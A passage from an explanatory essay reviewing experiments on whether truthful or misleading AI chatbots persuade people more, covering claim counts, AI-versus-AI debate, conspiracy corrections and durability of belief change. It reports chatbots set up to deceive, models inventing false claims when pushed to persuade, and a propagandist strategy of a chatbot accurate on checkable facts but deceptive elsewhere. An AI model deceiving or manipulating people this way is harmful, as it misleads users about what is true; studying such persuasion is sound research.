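Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. Gentzkow and colleagues' model predicts this for people who have no trusted way to check what they are told. Liu and colleagues' results may differ because their quiz takers knew 70 per cent of the answers and so had more chances to notice when the AI was wrong.

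The 67 per cent figure is the most worrying one for the long-run argument. These participants were very confident in their correct answers, but they knew the AI had been right four times, and two-thirds of them then followed it to a wrong answer. Its history of truthful answers made the lie more effective. A propagandist could exploit this by building a chatbot that is accurate on everything users can check and deceptive on a few things they can't.

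Jones and colleagues found some advantage for the truth, mainly on questions where people were confident. In the two experiments that ended with questions people were unsure about, the AI had no track record in the first conversations. In those conversations it changed minds 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. In a later experiment without feedback, true answers had a similar advantage in the first four conversations, but none when the AI just stated an answer without discussing it. This suggests that discussion helped people spot weak arguments. The truth had no advantage on the questions people knew least about, where they most needed help.

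A fourth experiment, with feedback, used GPT-5 and human advisers. GPT-5 changed minds 78 per cent of the time with true answers and 63 per cent with false ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Human advisers changed minds 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones. The participants were psychology undergraduates in the first three experiments and Americans from an online panel in the fourth.

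### Why more claims persuade

The largest experiments were about politics, and the AI often argued for a policy or candidate where neither side was simply true. These experiments therefore cannot show whether true conclusions win, but they provide some evidence about what makes an AI persuasive and whether listeners notice inaccuracy.

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 towards Harris, but few changed how they planned to vote. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that voters in Canada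 and Poland moved about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots' effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied the model, its training and its instructions in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, and in those conversations the AI made about 22 checkable claims. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin's, told Scientific American that a bot pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts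 making up false ones.

On that account, lying is a by-product of producing more claims and does not itself persuade. In one test that supports this reading, a model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of extensive lying.

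The newest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, AI and human persuaders tried to change opinions on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further.

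The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

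Listeners barely noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and listeners felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims. In terms of the drug example, they moved up or down the scale by about the same amount whether a report was real or invented. The long-run argument works only if people give more weight to better evidence, and these conversations showed little sign that they did.

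A truthful AI can still win a contest decided by the number of claims if it has more true claims available than its rival can find or invent. Newer models may make this easier. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7 per cent of its claims were above the study's accuracy threshold. But a misleading AI that can produce so many accurate claims also has less need for false ones.

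The same study found that "disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion", in the words of its subtitle. This would be expected if people allow for a source's motives, as the aware reader does. *Just the Facts* detected no such effect in conversations about conspiracy theories, so a warning may not always work. Because a truthful persuader is also trying to persuade people, a warning would probably weaken it too.

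### When the same people hear both sides

Very few experiments stage a belief contest, with an accurate AI and a misleading one addressing the same people. Most studies of AI persuaders compare separate groups, so they cannot show how people respond when one AI can answer the other.

In the closest test, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated over three rounds, arguing for opposite answers, and the judge could question either of them. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

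| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposing AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |

With a single adviser, the truth had an advantage that doesn't show in the overall result. Judges who started out wrong switched 75 per cent of the time when a right adviser disagreed with them, while judges who started out right switched 51 per cent of the time when a wrong adviser did. But most judges started out right, so wrong advisers had more opportunities to mislead than right advisers had to correct. Wrong advisers talked judges out of a right answer in 71 sessions, and right advisers talked them out of a wrong one in 62. An accurate source can therefore be more persuasive in each disagreement and still not raise accuracy overall.

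Hearing both sides helped people who were already right keep their answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptical judges improved by 7 points after debates and 5 after single advisers, a difference too small to show that debate was better for them.

This is encouraging for a truthful AI that can reach the same audience as its rival. But the contest was fair, in that both sides were equally capable, had sources to cite and got equal time, and the judges heard each in turn. Almost a third of the judgements were still wrong afterwards. There was also no group that reconsidered without an AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

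Debate between AIs did not improve judges' accuracy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges answered questions about a story with help from advisers who could quote from it. They were right 78 per cent of the time with two AI debaters and 80 per cent with one AI adviser. With human advisers, debate raised accuracy from 74 to 84 per cent. The AI debaters quoted much less evidence than the humans and often repeated themselves, so the difference may reflect how weak those models were. Judging by its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a benefit from debate, at least for human judges.

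Costello and colleagues' corrections are close to a contest in which the sides take turns. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy, a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points and ended almost 6 points lower than at the start. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, then dropped to 10 per cent after the correction.

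The correcting AI had advantages that a real one would lack. It spoke immediately after the first AI, had the last word, and could read the whole earlier conversation, including the first AI's secret instructions. The researchers had also told participants that they had probably heard false claims. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard an AI argue against their conspiracy theory received corrections too, and their belief stayed down. But nobody tested the reverse order, in which a truthful AI speaks first and a misleading one then accuses it of lying.

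### What people would pass on

The clearest advantage for the truth was in what people said they would post publicly. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

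People who came to believe a conspiracy theory were much less willing to share their new view than people who stopped believing one. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share claims that may be false because doing so could damage their reputation. The difference was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued for.

This result bears on the premise about exposure because, in Assaad and colleagues' simulations, what a group believes depends on what its members pass on. Participants in the experiment passed on more of the truth. If that pattern holds outside the experiment, each person persuaded by a truthful AI would spread its claims to more people than each person persuaded by a misleading one. However, the posts were imaginary, the participants had started out unsure, and propagandists can publish their own posts without persuading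 anyone else to.

### From one conversation to long exposure

Experiments with single conversations can measure how much an AI shifts a person's belief. Because researchers randomly choose what each person hears, these experiments can also show that the AI caused the shift. But the long-run argument depends on the difference between shifts towards the truth and shifts away from it, and even a small difference matters if it accumulates.

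Suppose someone near 50 per cent has one conversation with a truthful AI and one with a misleading AI, and the truthful one moves them 4 points further than the misleading one does. That is an average gain of 2 points per conversation, or 0.08 on the log-odds scale, about the same as the drift that eventually led the drug readers to the truth. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 1-point advantage for truth to a 4-point advantage for falsehood. In the second, it ran from a 3.6-point advantage for truth to a 1.7-point advantage for falsehood. Experiments with about a thousand people therefore can't reliably detect an advantage that would decide the outcome after a hundred conversations. Finding no truth advantage in one conversation neither refutes nor supports the long-run argument.

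The calculation also assumes that shifts in belief last and add up, but how long they lasted varied across studies. The 2024 reduction in conspiracy belief was nearly intact after two months. In Lin's experiments, about a third of the change remained weeks later. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI's effect on policy opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. In a fourth experiment in that study, people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision.

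These studies differ in topic, participants and timing, so they cannot show that true beliefs last longer than false ones. Testing that would require leaving some people misled for months. For good ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues made sure that everyone an AI had tried to mislead was corrected before leaving the study. The evidence on how long an AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs lasts therefore comes only from people who talked to a truthful AI.

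Paid volunteers also give an AI more attention than most people would. In the contest with experts, a typical conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain made a similar point about Lin's study, whose participants had chosen to enrol and knew they were in an experiment. Velez and colleagues' field experiment was closer to ordinary use. After five weeks, only a third of the people the chatbots were meant to persuade had heard the argument, so the researchers added suggested topics to the chatbot's home page.

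Even repeated conversations in a laboratory leave out much of what happens over months. Jones and colleagues' participants had five conversations with one AI and could not check its answers elsewhere. Rani and colleagues followed people for a month, but their chatbot always argued for the truth. A direct test would give people months of access to two rival AIs, one accurate and one misleading, and vary which one they heard more often and which one they heard last. Researchers could use harmless questions, like the physics puzzles in Jones and colleagues' quiz, and tell everyone the right answers at the end.
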